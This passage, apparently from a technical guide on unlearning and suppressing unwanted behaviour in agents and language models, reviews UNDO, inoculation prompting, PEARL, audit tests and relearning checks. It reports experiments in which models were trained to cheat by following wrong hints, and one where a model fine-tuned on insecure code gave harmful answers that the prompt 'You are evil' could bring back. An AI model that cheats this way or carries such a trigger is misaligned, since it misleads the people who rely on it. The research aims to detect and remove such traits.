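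damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

The developer starts from the suppressed model when α is zero, and from fresh random weights when α and β are both one. With a larger α, the model needs more training to repair but relearns the behaviour more slowly. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computation. UNDO also needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data, whereas perfect filtering would require labelling all of it.

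These results may not carry over to a general skill like navigation. Korean is easier to remove because a network doesn't learn it from English text. But suppose a developer uses the decremental method to make an agent fail in grid 1, then trains a fresh network to copy that agent in the other nineteen grids. The new network will learn to go round obstacles, so it will presumably do well in grid 1 again unless the developer includes grid 1 in the copying.

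### Tying the behaviour to a prompt

Sometimes a developer wants to keep data that teach both a useful skill and an unwanted trait. *Inoculation prompting* adds an instruction to show the trait to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which compares several such defences, the developer can draw the instruction at random from a small set and put it at the start of the user's first message.

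The method relies on training changing a model least when the model already gives the target output a high probability. If the model makes a single choice with probability p, the training update toward that choice is proportional to 1 − p. If the model would write a piece of insecure code with probability 0.01, this factor is 0.99. If an instruction to write insecure code raises the probability to 0.9, the factor is only 0.1, so the weights change much less.

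Tan and colleagues, in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested this on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on insecure code leads it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. During training, they told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Afterwards, without this instruction, the model showed no broad misalignment. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought back the harmful answers, and prompts about writing code, even secure code, brought back some of them. The model had learned the trait but usually showed it only when something in the prompt resembled the training instruction.

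Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training left less of it afterwards. A developer can therefore test instructions before training and choose the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. An effective instruction can be hard to find, though. The prompts in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to bring out the trait, possibly because the original model refused harmful requests. The best of ten rewordings asked the model to play a villainous and wicked advisor.

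The method works more by reducing the training signal for the trait than by adding a signal against it. It could suit a developer who can't replace an environment that rewards cheating, as long as nobody later uses a prompt that triggers the cheating.

### Training the model to recover

In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b to cheat by fine-tuning it on 2,000 multiple-choice examples, most of which contained a wrong hint that the model was supposed to follow. They then compared three ways of stopping the cheating: fine-tuning on correct answers, ordinary reinforcement learning, and their own variant, PEARL. To see whether the suppression lasted, they trained the resulting models on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

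The table gives the cheating rate. Among the questions a model answers correctly without a hint, this is the percentage on which it switches to a wrong answer when the hint suggests it.

| Model | Cheating rate | After unrelated training |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 26.1 | not reported |
| Trained to cheat | 70.3 | not reported |
| Then fine-tuned on correct answers | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 12.7 |
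| Then PEARL | 1.7 | 3.8 |

The first row shows the rate to expect if the cheating examples had been left out. The released model had never trained on them, but it still followed the wrong hint 26.1% of the time. All three methods brought the rate well below that because they rewarded or demonstrated ignoring the hint.

PEARL differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in where the model's attempts begin. The team recorded answers in which the model cheated, cut them off at random points, and had the model continue from those points as well as answer the original question from the start. It then reinforced the attempts that scored above average for their starting point. This gives the model practice at stopping after it has started to cheat, which it would get little of in ordinary reinforcement learning if it rarely started to cheat.

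The difference between PEARL and ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain. The test had only 200 questions. PEARL's 1.7% corresponds to two questions, and ordinary fine-tuning's 6.0% to seven. On a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL when the team trained both versions on many new cheating examples. The difference between leaving the cheating examples out and training against cheating was larger and appeared on both Qwen3-4B and the larger model.

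The next table summarises where each method starts and what it needs.

| Method | Starting weights | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decremental, poisoning | Old | The removed environment, or stored steps from it |
| Inverted loss | New | Labelled steps from all the environments |
| Gradient routing | New | Labels for some of the unwanted data before training |
| Distillation after unlearning | New | A suppressed model to copy, and text to copy it on |
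| UNDO | Old, mixed with noise | The same |
| Inoculation prompting | Old | An instruction that brings out the trait |
| PEARL | Old | Recorded examples of the behaviour, and a way to score answers |

### Comparing the right agents

To check whether any of these methods has worked for environment u, a developer needs to test the resulting agent in u alongside four others: an untrained agent, an agent trained in every environment, an agent retrained without u, and an agent retrained without an unrelated environment v.

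The untrained agent shows what complete ignorance looks like. A new network that always chooses its highest estimate might walk into a wall for ever, so an agent that moves at random is a more useful baseline. The share of the original skill that agent x has kept is

[J(x, u) − J(random, u)] ÷ [J(full, u) − J(random, u)].

The same formula works with steps in place of reward. If a random agent needed 3,000 steps in grid 1, a figure chosen only for illustration, the share that the agent kept after the decremental method would be (55.8 − 3,000) ÷ (19.34 − 3,000), or about 99%. The agent took almost three times as many steps as before, but on this assumption its step count was still far closer to its original level than to a random agent's.

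The agent retrained without v is a control. Dropping any environment leaves less to practise on, and retraining starts from different random weights, so either could change the agent's performance in u. The loss that comes specifically from dropping u is

J(without v, u) − J(without u, u).

The control environment v should have as little in common with u as possible. If v were a near-copy of u, dropping it might remove some of the same knowledge, and the difference would be too small.

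| Result in u | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The agent without u does as well as the fully trained agent | The remaining environments teach the behaviour, or the developer has missed a copy |
| The agents without u and without v both do worse | Less practice, or chance |
| Only the agent without u does worse | Training in u taught something the others did not |

Each kind of agent needs several training runs because changing the random seed alone can change an agent's habits. This is practical in the grid world, where ten runs for each of the three trained agents, at about 199 seconds per run, would take roughly 100 minutes. To check for a habit, the developer should measure how often it occurs rather than the reward, and should choose in advance how low the rate has to be.

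### Testing for traces of particular data

An agent can perform exactly as well as before even if retraining has removed all influence of the disputed data. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a test for that influence in *TrajDeleter*. Their agents learn to control simulated robots from stored recordings, without acting in the environment during training. The developer wants to remove some of the recordings.

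The test, called TrajAuditor, fine-tunes the original agent on all the data to make five "shadow" agents, so all five are known to have trained on the disputed recordings. For each recording, it collects the reward that each shadow agent predicts at each moment. It repeats this with small random changes to the recorded states to measure how much the predictions normally vary. It then compares the tested agent's predictions with the shadow agents' average. If the difference is unusually large, the test classifies the recording as no longer influencing the agent.

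The table gives the percentage of removed recordings that the test still detected, averaged over experiments that removed 1% and 5% of the data. Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D are simulated robots that learn to move forward.

| Agent | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 2.7 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the remaining data | 73.8 | 49.2 | 60.1 |
| Altered by Gong and colleagues' method | 7.35 | 0.45 | 9.45 |

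Retraining removed nearly all detectable traces of the recordings, while a short period of fine-tuning without them left many. The test still detected 75% to 81% of the recordings that had stayed in the retrained agents' training data, so the agents' new weights can't explain the low detection rates for the removed recordings. The test misses about a fifth of the recordings that an agent has trained on, so a negative result for one recording is weak evidence of removal.

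The results for the team's own unlearning method are harder to interpret. Like the decremental method, it lowers the agent's estimates for the recordings to be removed. The test treats unusual estimates as evidence of removal, so an agent trained to have unusual estimates should pass easily. A fairer test would also check whether the estimates resemble those of a retrained agent. The altered agents did earn almost as much reward as retrained ones, with average differences of 0.9% to 2.2%. The method took about three minutes, while retraining took more than three hours.

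A version of this test could help distinguish the influence of grid 1 from general skill in Ye and colleagues' agents. If a retrained agent did well in grid 1 but its estimates there differed clearly from those of agents trained in it, retraining would have removed that influence and left the general skill.

### Probing features and timing relearning

An agent's behaviour and reward estimates can both change while its underlying features stay much the same. A linear probe can test whether the agent's frozen features still represent something specific to u, such as the position of the storeroom in building 7. The developer should run the same probe on all the comparison agents, including the untrained one. If the probe can recover the storeroom's position from the altered agent's features but not from the retrained agent's, the altered agent has probably kept that knowledge.

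Another check is to train the agent on the removed material again and see how fast the behaviour returns. Xu, Yue and colleagues did this with Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026). They made 100 removal requests in a row, each time training the model to predict the unwanted text badly. Then they briefly fine-tuned it on the same text. They also measured how far its internal features had moved from those of the original model. The table gives Yi-6B's accuracy on the removed text at three learning rates, which set the size of the weight changes.

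| Learning rate | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning | Feature shift before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 78.9% | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 78.9% | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 78.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

Accuracy after unlearning was a poor guide to what relearning could restore. Two models had similarly low accuracy, 9.1% and 0.0%, but relearning restored almost everything the first had lost and very little of what the second had lost. The feature shift predicted this difference before any relearning, and the pattern held across four random seeds. However, unlearning did not succeed in the second model, because its accuracy on the text it was supposed to keep also fell to zero and rose only to 1.8% after relearning.

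In another experiment, the team updated only the most influential weights, and the forgetting was targeted and apparently lasting. Accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. This test was easier to pass, though, because the fine-tuning used none of the removed text. In the main experiments, a tenth of that text was enough to restore performance.

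Xu and colleagues had no retrained model for comparison, because retraining a large language model costs so much, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery was old knowledge coming back and how much was new learning. A developer with smaller agents can avoid this problem by giving the altered agent and the agent retrained without u the same amount of practice in u. If the altered agent improves faster from a similar starting score, its old weights probably still hold part of the skill.

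Measuring a shift in features requires the same care. The team's distance measure compares directions inside the network with those of the original model. This makes sense when one model is an altered copy of the other, but two networks trained from different random weights can represent the same thing along different directions. For a retrained agent, the developer should use a measure unaffected by rotations of these directions, such as the centred kernel alignment that Yong and colleagues used on their classifiers.

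Relearning is also of little use for testing an agent that already does well in u, like the retrained agent in grid 1, because the agent has little left to improve. The developer can instead measure how quickly it learns a detail that only u contained. To test for a habit, the developer can reward the habit again for a while, as He and colleagues did when they trained their models on new cheating examples, and compare how fast the altered agent picks it up with how fast an agent that never had it does.
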